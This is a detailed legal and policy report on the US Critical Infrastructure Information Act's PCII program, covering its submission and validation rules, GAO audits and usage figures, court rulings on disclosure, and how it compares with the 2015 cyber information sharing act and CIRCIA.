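Once the office has validated a submission, it can remove the PCII status only if the company asks in writing or the office finds that the information was customarily public at the time of submission. If the same facts become public later, or a new law requires companies to report them to DHS, the original submission remains PCII. Under such a law, DHS could still demand the information, but it could not release the voluntary submission.

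### A water utility files a report

Suppose a water utility discovers that an outsider could use a maintenance connection to shut down its pumps. The utility sends a report to the program office, which receives it on 2 March 2026. The report carries the express statement, but nobody has signed the certification.

The report is protected from 2 March despite this defect. The office has until 1 April to acknowledge the report and point out the missing certification. The utility receives the notice on 20 March, so it has until 19 April to respond. The rule counts calendar days and 19 April is a Sunday, so the utility's lawyer sends the signed certification on Friday 10 April to be safe. If the utility had missed the deadline, the office could have ended the presumption of protection.

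A newspaper files a FOIA request for the report on 1 May, while the office is still reviewing whether to validate it. The office must treat the report as PCII during the review and refuse to release it.

In June, a reviewer notices that most of the report concerns routine pump maintenance and doubts that it relates to security. The office sends an initial decision dated 15 June and must receive any answer by 15 July. The utility replies on 1 July that the maintenance schedule shows when the connection is open and an attacker could use it. On 3 August the program manager accepts this explanation and validates the whole report. The office marks it and sends the utility a validation letter.

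The process has taken five months without anyone breaking a time limit. If the program manager had instead refused the report on 3 August, the office would have had until 2 September to return it.

### Handling after validation

The office marks each document as PCII, exempt from release under FOIA and similar laws. The marking also warns that unauthorized release may lead to criminal and administrative penalties. The tracking number stays with the information. According to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who prepares a new document from PCII must add the same protection statement, a cover sheet, and a label in the header and footer.

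Access is limited to government employees and contractors who have completed annual training, have homeland security duties and need to know the particular information. The rule also provides for background checks where practicable, but CISA may waive them in urgent circumstances. CISA's *PCII Program Outreach Products Catalog* (2025) lists recent guides to emailing PCII and storing it on government computers, but the program's main procedures manual dates from April 2009.

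The physical precautions are fairly modest and lighter than those for classified documents, though they may be adequate for most utility reports. The interim rule allowed PCII to be stored in a locked drawer and destroyed in an ordinary paper shredder, and in 2006 DHS declined to require encryption for every transmission. The current rule calls for a "secure environment" and a secure means of delivery, which the program manager chooses in line with federal standards. Computer systems that hold PCII must meet the government's information security requirements.

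A contractor may receive PCII once the program manager or a PCII officer certifies that the contractor is working for the purposes of the CII Act. Each of its employees who handles the information must sign a nondisclosure agreement. A state or local government normally makes an arrangement with the program manager first, agreeing to use every available legal defense against disclosure under its own records laws and to handle leaks by its staff under its own criminal code or code of conduct. It needs its own rules for leaks because the CII Act's criminal penalty applies only to federal officers and employees, and DHS concluded that it had no power to extend the penalty to others.

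Submitters have little control over who in the federal government reads their reports. Before the final rule, four commenters asked for a role in deciding who gets access, and DHS turned them down. In 2016 the department acknowledged that the program was not set up to let submitters audit access to their information. If CISA finds that someone has lost or leaked a report, it must notify the submitter, unless doing so could hamper an investigation or harm security interests.

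The rule and CISA's instructions are hard to reconcile on whether the protections cover the company's own copy. The rule defines "direct" use in a civil suit to include pretrial discovery, and extends the ban to copies that the submitter keeps. But CISA tells submitters in its instructions that the protections apply "only to the information in the hands of the government." A company would be wise to assume that its own files remain open to discovery.

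### Public warnings

The act already allowed the government to issue warnings based on PCII if it concealed the source, and DHS revised the rule in 2006 so that these warnings would not need the submitter's consent. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the director of CISA, or the head of CISA's infrastructure security or cybersecurity division must normally authorize a warning to the public. If none of them can do so in time for the warning to be effective, it can go out without their approval.

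In the water utility's case, CISA could tell other utilities to close a certain type of maintenance connection without naming the town where someone found the problem. If only one utility used that equipment, the department would have to weigh the urgency and possible harm against the risk of revealing the source. It may consult the submitter about the wording but does not have to.

Warnings can also reach foreign governments. The interim rule had a separate provision on sharing PCII with them, which DHS removed in 2006 after commenters complained that the act did not authorize it. Ten years later, DHS reported that it had not shared PCII with any foreign government but believed it could do so through agreements.

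### The bar on collateral regulatory use

Under section 29.3(b), an agency that receives PCII may not use it for "collateral regulatory purposes," such as checking compliance with environmental or workplace safety laws, unless both the program manager and the submitter consent in writing. Section 29.8(b) also bars indirect use. If the water utility's report mentions that the utility stores chlorine improperly, a safety regulator who reads the report cannot base a fine on that passage.

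The regulator can still act on the same fact if it comes from another source. DHS's *Using & Disseminating PCII* advises officials that if they find the same information in an unprotected document, they may use it as that document allows, as long as they reveal nothing more from the protected one. An inspector who finds the chlorine on a routine visit can therefore report it.

Some commenters doubted that this separation would work. They argued that an official who also has regulatory duties cannot forget what a protected report contained and will inevitably use it. DHS replied that it would consider this when choosing who could see a report, and that a company could discuss restrictions with the program office before submitting anything. A company worried about this should probably do so, because it would be difficult to prove afterward that a protected report had prompted an inspection.

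## How much the program has been used, from 2004 to now

The program office received six submissions in the three months after it opened in February 2004, though its staff had worried that industry would flood it with documents on the first day. In Route Fifty's *Response slow to DHS protected info sharing* (2004), the program manager, Frederick Herr, said the slow pace had at least let the office test and adjust its procedures. Most of the submissions had arrived in formats the office did not expect.

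### GAO's count in January 2006

Tom Davis and Robert Bennett, two of the legislators who had pushed hardest for protection, requested an audit with Representative Todd Platts, although the CII Act did not require one. GAO conducted it between May 2005 and February 2006. GAO read the program's rules and manuals, watched how the office handled submissions, and interviewed the office's staff, agencies that had used PCII, and groups that could speak for potential submitters, such as the American Chemistry Council and the Edison Electric Institute. Because GAO relied on interviews rather than a survey of companies, the audit is better evidence of what the office received than of why most companies sent nothing.

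By January 2006 the office had received 289 submissions. It had validated 266 and rejected 14, an acceptance rate of 95 percent. It was still reviewing 8, and one submitter had withdrawn. The rejected submissions generally lacked an express statement or did not contain CII, even after the office had asked the submitter for more information.

After the first six, submissions arrived at about 14 a month. GAO counted submissions rather than companies, so a few active submitters could account for many of them. The validated material included risk and vulnerability assessments of individual facilities in energy, food, banking and chemicals, along with data on operations and security methods.

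The program was little used even though the office had distributed about 4,000 brochures and more than 2,300 fact sheets, and had discussed the program in over 30 trade articles. Some companies may never have heard of it, but that probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

The office had trained about 750 people to handle PCII, more than twice the number of submissions, but roughly 650 of them were DHS employees or contractors. Only the state of Maryland and the Food and Drug Administration's food safety center had completed the accreditation that allowed them to store PCII themselves.

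### What the government did with the reports

By the time of the audit, DHS had not used PCII in any advisory, alert or warning. The department's intelligence office did not find PCII essential because the office concentrated on immediate threats, while PCII mostly described vulnerabilities. In February 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA) became the first agency outside DHS to receive PCII, which it used to research a computer incident. An NSA official told GAO that the information had some value but had not changed the agency's conclusions. The NSA did not plan to seek accreditation.

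Two other cases were more encouraging. DHS's cyber security division said PCII had been important in investigating an incident, and the owners would not have provided it without the act. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) learned that a state had useful information but would not share it without protection. FEMA asked the state to submit the information to the program, then used it to develop general advice on dam security.

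Opponents of the act had asked for an example of a voluntary report that Exemption 4 would fail to protect, and neither case is quite such an example. The cases do suggest that some owners refused to share information until they had the new protection, whether or not the older law would have protected it. That fits the FBI's argument in 2002 that companies' doubts about the law mattered even if the doubts were mistaken.

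### What GAO thought was wrong

GAO named four challenges. DHS had not defined what information the government needed or determined how it would use what it received. It also had not convinced companies that their information would be safe or shown them that they would benefit from sharing it.

The first two had become circular. Program officials said companies would not know what to submit until agencies identified their needs. An official elsewhere in DHS said the department would have difficulty deciding how to use PCII until companies submitted more of it. Maryland and California had avoided this problem by deciding what information they needed before they applied for accreditation.

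Companies doubted that their reports would be protected for several reasons. They could not control which federal officials saw a report. They had to send it directly to DHS, even if they had worked with another agency for years and trusted it more. No court had yet ruled on the act, and DHS had missed three target dates for the final rule in 2005. Contractors and state officials who leaked a report also faced lighter penalties than federal employees.

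GAO made four recommendations, and GAO later closed all of them as implemented:

| Recommendation to DHS | GAO's reason for closing it |
|---|---|
| Set a deadline for sending the final rule to other agencies for review | DHS issued the final rule on 1 September 2006 |
| Define what information agencies need and how they will use it | The program published answers to frequently asked questions |
| Determine whether submitter control and direct submission to other agencies would increase submissions | The final rule allowed indirect submission and categorical inclusions |
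| Expand incentives for users, such as sharing between states | Officials could share PCII with other authorized recipients, and the program had accredited four states |

The second closure looks generous, because a page of questions and answers can describe what kind of information qualifies but is a poor substitute for an agency telling an industry which weaknesses it wants to hear about. The third closure leaves out submitter control, which DHS had declined to grant in the final rule. None of GAO's reasons mentions an increase in submissions, so the closures show that DHS acted on the recommendations but not that more companies used the program as a result.

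### Reports sent and reports collected

A count like GAO's is hard to find for later years. DHS should be able to produce one, since every submission gets an identification number, as DHS's *PCII Protections from Disclosure* explains.

A total would also need to show how the information reached the program. A company may find a weakness and report it on its own initiative, which is the situation Congress mainly discussed in 2002. An agency may also ask for a particular kind of information. In 2006, for example, the Food and Drug Administration's food safety center was planning to ask dairies about the safety of the milk supply, and the program would protect their answers.

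A third possible source of PCII is the government's own visits to facilities, if owners claim protection for what they tell the assessors. In a March 2022 report on critical infrastructure, GAO repeated its 2014 finding that DHS offices had conducted or required thousands of vulnerability assessments. Some of these had nothing to do with PCII, and some were compulsory, but if the program protected even a modest share of the total, the protected assessments would outnumber the 289 submissions of the first two years.

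A large total from site assessments would be good evidence that owners value the protection once they have agreed to a visit. It would be much weaker evidence that they trust the program enough to volunteer a weakness the government doesn't know about. In an assessment, officials have already decided what they want to know, and the owner can expect an evaluation of the site in return. A company that reports on its own initiative has no such guidance from officials and can't expect an evaluation.

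Figures on the program's users have a similar problem. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a notice from June 2024, estimates that 700 people a year will register for two systems: the one that manages PCII and the CISA Gateway, a wider collection of infrastructure data and assessment tools. CISA attributed the increase from its previous estimate of 350 partly to a change in how it counted registrations and partly to an awareness campaign. The figure covers new accounts for government and private users, so it can't be compared with the 750 people trained by 2006. It also doesn't show how many companies submitted anything.

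### How often agencies cite the act

Agencies must report each year which Exemption 3 statutes they used to withhold records under FOIA. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3* compiles these reports. The editions for fiscal years 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025 give the following counts for the CII Act:

| Fiscal year | Homeland Security | Agency for International Development | Other agencies | Total |
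|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 24 | 2 (Justice) | 31 |
| 2023 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| 2024 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 31 |
| 2025 | 2 | 16 | 1 (State) | 19 |

Less information is available for earlier years. The fiscal year 2008 list in the Department of Justice's *Exemption 3 Statutes* (2009) has no entries from Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which contains the act, so it appears that no agency cited the act that year. GAO's *Freedom of Information Act* (2021) includes the act among 256 statutes that agencies used at least once between fiscal years 2010 and 2019.

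Homeland Security cited the act only eight times in the four years the table covers. It cited the law that protects transportation security information 20,639 times in 2025 alone.

The Agency for International Development accounts for 104 of the 115 citations, which is odd because it managed foreign aid and would not be an obvious recipient of reports about American power grids or banks. The Justice Department's tables include no explanation. The agency's FOIA staff may have been applying the act to records that never passed through the program, such as descriptions of the agency's own computer systems, but this is a guess. Whatever the reason, the government-wide totals are not a good measure of the program's activity.

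Homeland Security's low count is also a poor measure of submissions. An agency cites a statute only when someone requests a record the statute covers, and few people will request a report without knowing that it exists or which company submitted it. The program could hold thousands of documents and still produce only eight citations. But the count shows how rarely the department needs the FOIA exemption that dominated the debate before 2002.

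### Why companies have not used it more

Paperwork is probably the least important reason. The office gave submitters a chance to fix defects before it rejected anything, and it began accepting electronic submissions in August 2005. At a large company, getting lawyers to approve the disclosure probably takes much longer than filling in the form.

Only 8 of the 289 submissions were awaiting a decision in January 2006, and the law protected those in the meantime, so slow validation does not explain the early figures well. Delay may matter more to the officials who need the information. Under the procedures GAO described, the office made a submission available to authorized users after validating it, so a slow review could delay a report that another company needed to hear about.

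Overlap with other protections is a more plausible reason. Exemption 4 already covered much of what companies would volunteer, and several industries have secrecy laws of their own. GAO's 2021 report lists separate statutes for information about chemical facilities, water systems, ports, pipelines and the electric grid. In fiscal year 2025, agencies cited the electric grid statute and the CII Act 19 times each. Some of these laws cover information that companies must file, so they do not replace a program for voluntary reports. But a utility may already have a protected way to communicate with a regulator it knows. Since 2015, companies have also had a separate law for sharing cyber threat information.

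Distrust clearly played a part. The people GAO interviewed said that companies feared leaks, lawsuits and regulatory action, the risks the act was meant to reduce. The final rule addressed some of their complaints by letting other agencies receive submissions and making it harder for a report to lose its protection. If these complaints had been the main obstacles, submissions should have risen noticeably after 2006, but it is impossible to know whether they did without a later count that separates companies' own reports from site assessments. Trust in the FOIA exemption may also depend on how courts treat it, and the Justice Department's table for 2025 does not list the act among the statutes that a federal court has found to qualify under Exemption 3.

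The lack of any obvious return has the most evidence behind it. GAO had already reported in May 2005 that companies that shared information with DHS did not consistently get useful information back. A council of industry information-sharing centers had argued that the benefits of sharing were hard to discern, while the costs and risks were direct and foreseeable. In 2006, a company considering a submission would have found no public warning based on anyone else's submission.

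This problem remained in 2022. In that year's audit, 12 of the 25 infrastructure stakeholders GAO questioned on the subject wanted more information about threats specific to their regions. These stakeholders were a small group from selected industries, and the audit covered CISA's services in general rather than PCII. Another voluntary program in the audit, CISA's list of the most important infrastructure, also had trouble attracting participants, for reasons other than companies' fear of FOIA. No more than 14 of 56 states and territories had sent updates in any year since fiscal year 2017, and all ten infrastructure stakeholders asked about the list questioned its relevance or usefulness.

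Distrust and the lack of anything in return also reinforce each other. A company may accept some risk of a leak if it expects a timely warning about an intruder, but it has little reason to accept even a small one if it expects only an acknowledgment letter. Secrecy can make reporting less risky, but it doesn't give companies a reason to report. This may be why the financial industry's anonymous reporting system, which Alan Paller described in 2002, attracted so few reports of attacks in progress.

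### The program's present capacity

The program was still operating in mid-2025. CISA's July 2025 catalog of program documents lists an express statement and certification form from March 2025, a new cover sheet from June, and a 2024 guide to the electronic submission system. The catalog does not include an annual report or statistics on submissions, validation times or accredited agencies.

CISA's *Infrastructure Information* lists the program under a branch for protecting and sharing information, one of three branches in an office within CISA's Infrastructure Security Division. In 2006 the program office had four branches of its own, staffed by federal employees and contractors. This could mean the program has shrunk, but reorganizations often change titles without changing the number of people doing the work, and CISA's description gives no staff numbers.

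A company can therefore confirm that the program accepts submissions, but not how many reviewers it has or how quickly they work. Validation has no deadline, so a company with an urgent report would have to ask the office how soon someone could read it and who else could see it during the review.

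## How the protection has fared in court since 2009

In February 2009 a California appeals court decided whether submitting a record to the PCII program makes the submitter's own copy secret. The court knew of no earlier case on the relevant provision, so it relied on the wording of the CII Act and DHS's rule.

### The Santa Clara map

Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, kept a digital "basemap" that combined land parcels, streets, buildings, aerial photographs and the tax assessor's records. Justice McAdams recounts in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (2009) that the county had sold the map to 18 buyers, 15 of them government bodies, under nondisclosure agreements. In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, requested a copy under the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA. The coalition estimated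 that the parcel data alone would cost about $250,000 at the county's prices, but the records law generally lets an agency charge only for copying.

The county refused, and the coalition sued in October. In January 2007, the county told the trial court that it was submitting the map to California's Office of Homeland Security as CII. On appeal, it argued that DHS had validated the map as PCII and that federal law therefore overrode the state's records law.

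The county's security argument was that anyone could combine the map with aerial photographs to find weak spots in the water lines of the Hetch Hetchy reservoir system. The map was accurate to within a foot in built-up areas. An expert for the coalition answered that the map showed the strips of land above the pipes, not the pipes themselves, and that other sources gave the same locations.

The appeals court held that the CII Act did not apply, so it did not decide whether the act overrides state law. Subparagraph (E) of the act forbids a state or local government to release protected information "if provided to" that government. Santa Clara had provided the map to others and had not received it from DHS. McAdams wrote that "in the hands of the submitter, the nature of the information remains unchanged."

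The county's best argument came from section 29.8(g) of the rule, which exempts PCII from state disclosure laws without distinguishing between submitters and recipients. The court acknowledged this but found that the rest of the rule consistently referred to governments that "receive" PCII. It also noted that a government may use PCII only to protect infrastructure or in criminal matters. If the county's own map had been PCII, the county could hardly have kept using it for property records or selling it.

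The county also lost under state law. The trial court had found that parts of the map had nothing to do with infrastructure, and had asked why the assessed value of a house in San Jose should become secret because the county had submitted the map. It had also inferred from the county's sales of the map that security was not the county's overriding concern. The appeals court accepted these findings and ordered the map's release. It left only the fee for the trial court to settle.

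Critics of the act had predicted something like this in 2002. The county sought protection for a record after someone had sued to get it, and by the county's account the program office granted it. The court, rather than validation, stopped the attempt. McAdams quoted a law review article that said companies could not use DHS as a "black hole" for information that would otherwise have come to light.

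The decision matters most to publicly owned utilities. A city water department that submits a security audit must still answer requests for its own copy under its state's records law, and can refuse them only if an exemption in that law applies. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *California court orders release of county map data* quotes the coalition's director, who thought the reasoning could apply to virtually any government-created database in the state.

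For a private company, the decision is helpful but not conclusive. It binds California's trial courts, but not federal courts or those of other states. It also interprets subparagraph (E), while a company worried about a lawsuit relies on subparagraph (C), which bans direct use in civil actions and does not contain the words "if provided to."

### Exemption 3 in the federal courts

No federal court appears to have ruled on whether the CII Act qualifies under Exemption 3. The Department of Justice's July list, *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), has no entry for the act, but the list can miss rulings. For example, it omits a separate statute on military infrastructure security, although FOIA Advisor (2015) reports that a California federal court let the Pentagon withhold computer code under that statute in *Snyder v. Department of Defense*.

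The CII Act would very probably qualify as an Exemption 3 statute. Under the test in the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 3, a court first asks whether the statute itself exempts material from disclosure, and the CII Act provides that protected information "shall be exempt from disclosure" under FOIA. Secrecy statutes enacted since October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number, but the CII Act is not subject to this requirement because it was passed in 2002.

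A court then decides whether the statute covers the particular record, and an agency can lose at this stage. The Justice Department's list includes a statute on information that stores submit when they apply to accept food stamps, but the government lost the 2014 appeal that the list cites. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had requested each store's food stamp sales, and the court held that the statute did not cover these figures because they came from payment processors rather than the stores.

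In a case about PCII, a requester could similarly argue that a submission was not voluntary, was customarily public or had nothing to do with security. The requester could also ask for part of the document. DHS protects a qualifying submission as a whole, including material "reasonably necessary to explain" the CII. But FOIA requires agencies to release separable material, so a federal judge might ask the same question about unrelated pages that the Santa Clara trial court asked about house values.

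The agency would have to answer such arguments in some detail. In *Biddle v. Department of Defense*, a journalist sought records about the use of Google technology by the Pentagon's Algorithmic Warfare team. The Pentagon withheld about 5,000 pages, relying on the same military infrastructure statute as in *Snyder*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Pentagon had given "almost no specific information" about them. The judge denied both sides' motions without prejudice, which let the Pentagon try again (Mealey's, 2024, *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says*). A validation letter from the PCII program would give an agency more to show a judge, but the agency would probably still have to describe the record and explain why it qualifies.

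The lack of rulings is partly due to how rarely Homeland Security cites the act. Agencies also have other grounds for withholding infrastructure records. *Ruling Vastly Expands Official Secrecy on Infrastructure*, a press release from the environmental whistleblowers' group PEER, describes a case in which the federal appeals court in Washington let an agency withhold emergency plans and flood maps for two dams on the Rio Grande. The agency relied on FOIA's exemption for law enforcement records and did not need the CII Act.

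### The submitter's own copies

Neither Santa Clara nor the Justice Department's list, which covers only FOIA, settles what "used directly" means in subparagraph (C). DHS defines the phrase broadly in the Code of Federal Regulations, to cover any proceeding other than a criminal prosecution and "any drafts or copies of PCII retained by the submitter."

The last part of DHS's definition is hard to reconcile with section 673(c), which preserves everyone's ability to obtain CII "in a manner not covered by subsection (a)" and use it as the law permits. Suppose a water utility commissions a security audit in 2024 and submits it to the program in 2026. Before the submission, a customer suing the utility could have demanded the audit in discovery. Under DHS's definition, the utility's own copy becomes unusable in that suit once the utility submits the audit.

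DHS can point to the text of subparagraph (C), which protects "information" rather than a particular copy of it and forbids use by "any third party." Private litigants will rarely obtain the government's copy, since FOIA does not give them access to it. If the ban applied only to that copy, it would do little in private lawsuits beyond blocking subpoenas to the government and the use of leaked copies.

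A court could take a middle position and protect the report that a company writes for the program, along with its drafts, while leaving existing records open to discovery. Attorney-client privilege works similarly. A client's letter to a lawyer is privileged, but an old memo does not become privileged because the client attaches it to the letter. This seems the most sensible reading of the act, because it lets companies write candidly to the government and still gives section 673(c) a real effect. A judge who adopted it would have to read DHS's definition narrowly or reject part of it.

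### Proceedings at other agencies

The act's exclusion for information from regulatory proceedings does not specify which agency's proceedings count. DHS's rule limits the exclusion to the department's own proceedings, so a pipeline company can volunteer a document from another agency's licensing case.

The statute's wording suggests that Congress meant the exclusion to be broader than DHS reads it, because the main definition of "voluntary" refers to a particular agency and the exclusion refers to none. DHS's reading has some support, since the main definition concerns only whether DHS has used its legal powers, and one could read the exclusion the same way. DHS also objects that it cannot find out what a company has filed elsewhere. This explains why the department wanted a narrow exclusion, but it is little evidence of what Congress enacted.

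If a court rejected DHS's reading, the pipeline company's document would not count as voluntarily submitted. It would lose every protection in section 673(a)(1), including the FOIA exemption, even if the program office had validated it years earlier.

### Why DHS's readings carry less weight since Loper Bright

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it early and has held it consistently, and they must respect any authority Congress gave the agency to settle a question.

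DHS is in a weak position on retained copies because it has been inconsistent and its authority is narrow. CISA's instructions contradict the rule by telling submitters that the protections apply only to information in the government's hands. Section 673(e) of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title directs the department to set "uniform procedures for the receipt, care, and storage" of CII by federal agencies. Deciding what evidence a state court may admit, or which regulatory proceedings Congress had in mind, is not obviously a matter of receipt, care or storage.

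The same problem affects the rule that validation conclusively establishes a company's good faith, because a judge may now see no reason to let the program office decide that question.

*Loper Bright* probably changes less for FOIA. According to the Justice Department's guide, courts disagreed even before 2024 about whether to defer to agencies on Exemption 3 statutes or read them narrowly, in keeping with FOIA's preference for disclosure. The appeals court in Washington already started with the statute's plain meaning.

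None of this makes the rule invalid. Federal officials must still follow it, and a judge may agree with DHS. But a company that uses these definitions in a lawsuit is relying on DHS's opinion of what the act means.

### Leads from a protected report

The word "directly" also leaves open whether an opponent may use a protected report to find other evidence. Suppose the water utility's customers learn from a public warning or a leak that it reported an unsafe maintenance connection, then request its maintenance logs and question the engineer who inspected the connection. The customers appear free to use the logs and the testimony because neither is a copy of the submission.

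The CII Act's history supports this reading, since the bill that Representative Davis introduced in 2000 barred indirect use and the act does not. The act also lacks the language Congress used to prohibit the use of leads in the federal immunity statute. That statute lets prosecutors compel a witness to testify but bars them from using the testimony, or anything "directly or indirectly derived" from it, against that witness.

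Some uses are harder to classify. The customers' lawyer could surely ask the engineer when the utility learned of the problem. Asking what the utility told DHS is much closer to using the submission itself, and DHS's definition of use expressly includes discovery. Questions based entirely on a leaked report fall somewhere in between, and the act gives judges little guidance.

The rule bars even indirect use of PCII for unrelated regulation, so a private plaintiff with a lead is better placed to pursue it than a federal safety inspector with the same lead.

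### What the act adds to Exemption 4

After the *Argus Leader* won its appeal in 2014, the dispute over food stamp sales turned to Exemption 4 and reached the Supreme Court as *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Many courts had required proof that releasing information would cause substantial competitive harm before treating it as confidential, at least when the government had compelled a company to provide it. The Supreme Court rejected this requirement and held that commercial or financial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

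The ruling strengthened David Sobel's 2002 argument that Exemption 4 was already enough, because a test similar to the one the Washington appeals court adopted in 1992 now applies nationwide.

Congress had also made withholding harder in 2016, when it amended FOIA to let an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits release. The amendment expressly excludes Exemption 3 from this requirement, so an agency that withholds PCII under that exemption does not have to show harm.

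Courts have disagreed about what the foreseeable-harm test requires under Exemption 4. A federal trial court in California held in 2019 that the loss of confidentiality was itself the harm. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York required harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. The government has also argued that the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits the release of most Exemption 4 material. That prohibition would satisfy the test without proof of harm.

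An agency should easily be able to show that releasing details of a weakness would cause commercial harm if a thief could still exploit it. This may be harder if the company fixed the weakness years ago, and in that case the CII Act offers more certainty.

The act also protects the submitter's name better than Exemption 4 does, because it exempts the name explicitly. Under Exemption 4, an agency must show that the name itself is commercial information. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington held that the names of companies supplying an execution drug did not qualify merely because publicity could hurt their business. FOIA also exempts confidential sources, but in a suit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, DHS failed to show that all the companies whose names it had withheld had provided information, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage.

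| | CII Act, through Exemption 3 | Exemption 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | CII that a company volunteers to Homeland Security with an express statement | Private commercial or financial information, at least with an assurance of privacy |
| Proof of foreseeable harm | Not necessary | Necessary, unless the law prohibits release |
| Submitter's name | Exempt | Exempt only if it is itself commercial and confidential |
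| State disclosure laws | No release of copies that states receive from the program | No effect |
| Civil suits | No direct use | No restriction |

The act therefore offers a fairly small advantage under FOIA for most reports about current weaknesses. Its more distinctive benefits are the limits on civil suits, regulators and state governments, which Exemption 4 does not provide. The limit on civil suits depends most on DHS's untested definitions.

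Section 29.3(a) of the rule preserves any separate exemption that applies to a submission, so Exemption 4 can serve as a fallback if a court finds that a report is not PCII. But the agency has to raise it. In *Biddle*, the Pentagon originally cited four exemptions but defended only Exemption 3 in its motion. A company would do well to mark its report as confidential commercial information too, and to ask the agency to claim both Exemptions 3 and 4 if anyone sues for the report.

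## What later sharing laws changed, from 2015 to 2026

In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (the 2015 sharing act), which gave companies a second protected way to tell the government about security problems. In March 2022 it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires certain companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to CISA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the 2015 sharing act covers information that might prevent an incident, while CIRCIA covers incidents that have already happened.

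Together, the two laws cover most of the urgent reports that Congress discussed in 2002, such as warnings of an attack in progress, but neither replaced the CII Act. The PCII program is now most useful for longer documents, such as audits, risk assessments and recovery plans.

| | CII Act (2002) | 2015 sharing act | CIRCIA (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Non-public information on the security of critical infrastructure, including audits, risk assessments and plans | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | Reports of cyber incidents and ransom payments |
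| Who may receive it | The program office or a designee | Any federal agency, state and local governments, and other companies | CISA, which may share it with other federal agencies for listed purposes |
| Government review | Validation, but protection starts on receipt | None needed | None needed for protection |
| FOIA | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Civil suits | No direct use of the information; no immunity | Immunity for the sharing itself | No suit based solely on a required report; no use of the report as evidence |
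| Regulatory use | None for unrelated regulation without consent | None against lawful activity, but may inform cybersecurity rules | None against the reporting company if the report is the only source, with exceptions; may inform cybersecurity rules |
| Expiry | None | 11 December 2026 | None |

### A narrower class of information

The 2015 act protects two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as a security vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, an attacker's reconnaissance or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is a technique, device or procedure that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability.

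DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives examples of these indicators. A company could share log files that show a particular internet address testing its website for an unpatched flaw. A software publisher could report a vulnerability in its own product, and an engineering firm could describe the types of files an intruder took.

The main limit is that the 2015 act protects only "necessary" information. A company may add context, such as how a system normally behaves, only if an analyst needs it to understand the threat. A long security audit would contain some indicators, along with rankings of the company's sites, staffing details and plans for recovering from possible attacks, much of which would be hard to call necessary. The act would protect the indicators and leave the rest to other laws, while the PCII program protects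 the whole of a qualifying document.

### Speed and formality

A company can claim the 2015 act's protections without any special wording when it emails a threat indicator to CISA or enters it in a web form. But it must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, or it loses those protections. CISA also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that lets computers exchange indicators without anyone filling in a form. The act requires Homeland Security to automatically relay what it receives to the Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and Treasury departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

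The PCII program requires more paperwork than Automated Indicator Sharing, although its legal protection also begins on receipt (CISA, 2023). It is slower to get information to people who can use it, at least under the 2006 procedures, which made them wait for validation. Automated Indicator Sharing sends an indicator to all its participants once CISA has analyzed it and removed sensitive details, and it withholds the submitter's name from them unless the submitter agrees to share it.

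### Immunity for sharing

Under the 2015 act, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against private companies for sharing threat information in line with the act. For example, if the water utility with the unsafe maintenance connection sends CISA its connection logs, a customer whose internet address appears in them might sue under a state privacy law. The utility would have a strong defense, because the act also overrides conflicting federal and state laws. But if an intruder shuts off the water, customers can still sue the utility for poor security, because the immunity covers only the sharing of information.

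A company that reports to the government has immunity if it uses Homeland Security's system, writes to its own federal regulator about a threat, or follows up with another agency on an indicator it has already shared. A company that sends a new indicator straight to the FBI gets the act's other protections but not immunity.

The CII Act bars an opponent in a civil suit from directly using a company's own report against it, which DHS and DOJ list among the protections unique to the PCII program. The Act gives no immunity for sharing, so a company worried about being sued for handing over data needs the 2015 act.

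DHS and DOJ confirm that a company may use both laws at once if it meets the requirements of each. The water utility could send the intruder's internet addresses through CISA's web form on the first day, then submit its audit of every maintenance connection to the PCII program a few weeks later.

The 2015 act also protects companies when they share threat data with each other and, unlike the CII Act, exempts that sharing from antitrust law.

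The 2015 act may also help publicly owned utilities, whose own copies the Santa Clara decision left outside the CII Act. According to DHS and DOJ guidance, the 2015 act exempts indicators shared "by or with" a state or local government from state disclosure laws. A city water department could therefore argue that its own copy of an indicator is exempt, although the guidance does not have the force of law.

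### Limits on regulators

Congress wrote limits on regulatory use into the 2015 act and CIRCIA. The CII Act has only a general restriction on what federal employees may do with PCII, and the explicit ban on unrelated regulatory use comes from DHS's rule. DHS and DOJ cite subparagraph (B) of the CII Act for this ban, but that subparagraph concerns private conversations with officials. If a court refused to follow DHS's rule, a company would have a stronger legal basis for protection under the newer laws.

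Both newer laws let agencies use reports to inform cybersecurity regulations, whereas DHS has told officials that they may not use PCII for rule-making at all. A company that fears its report will lead to new rules for its industry may therefore prefer the PCII program.

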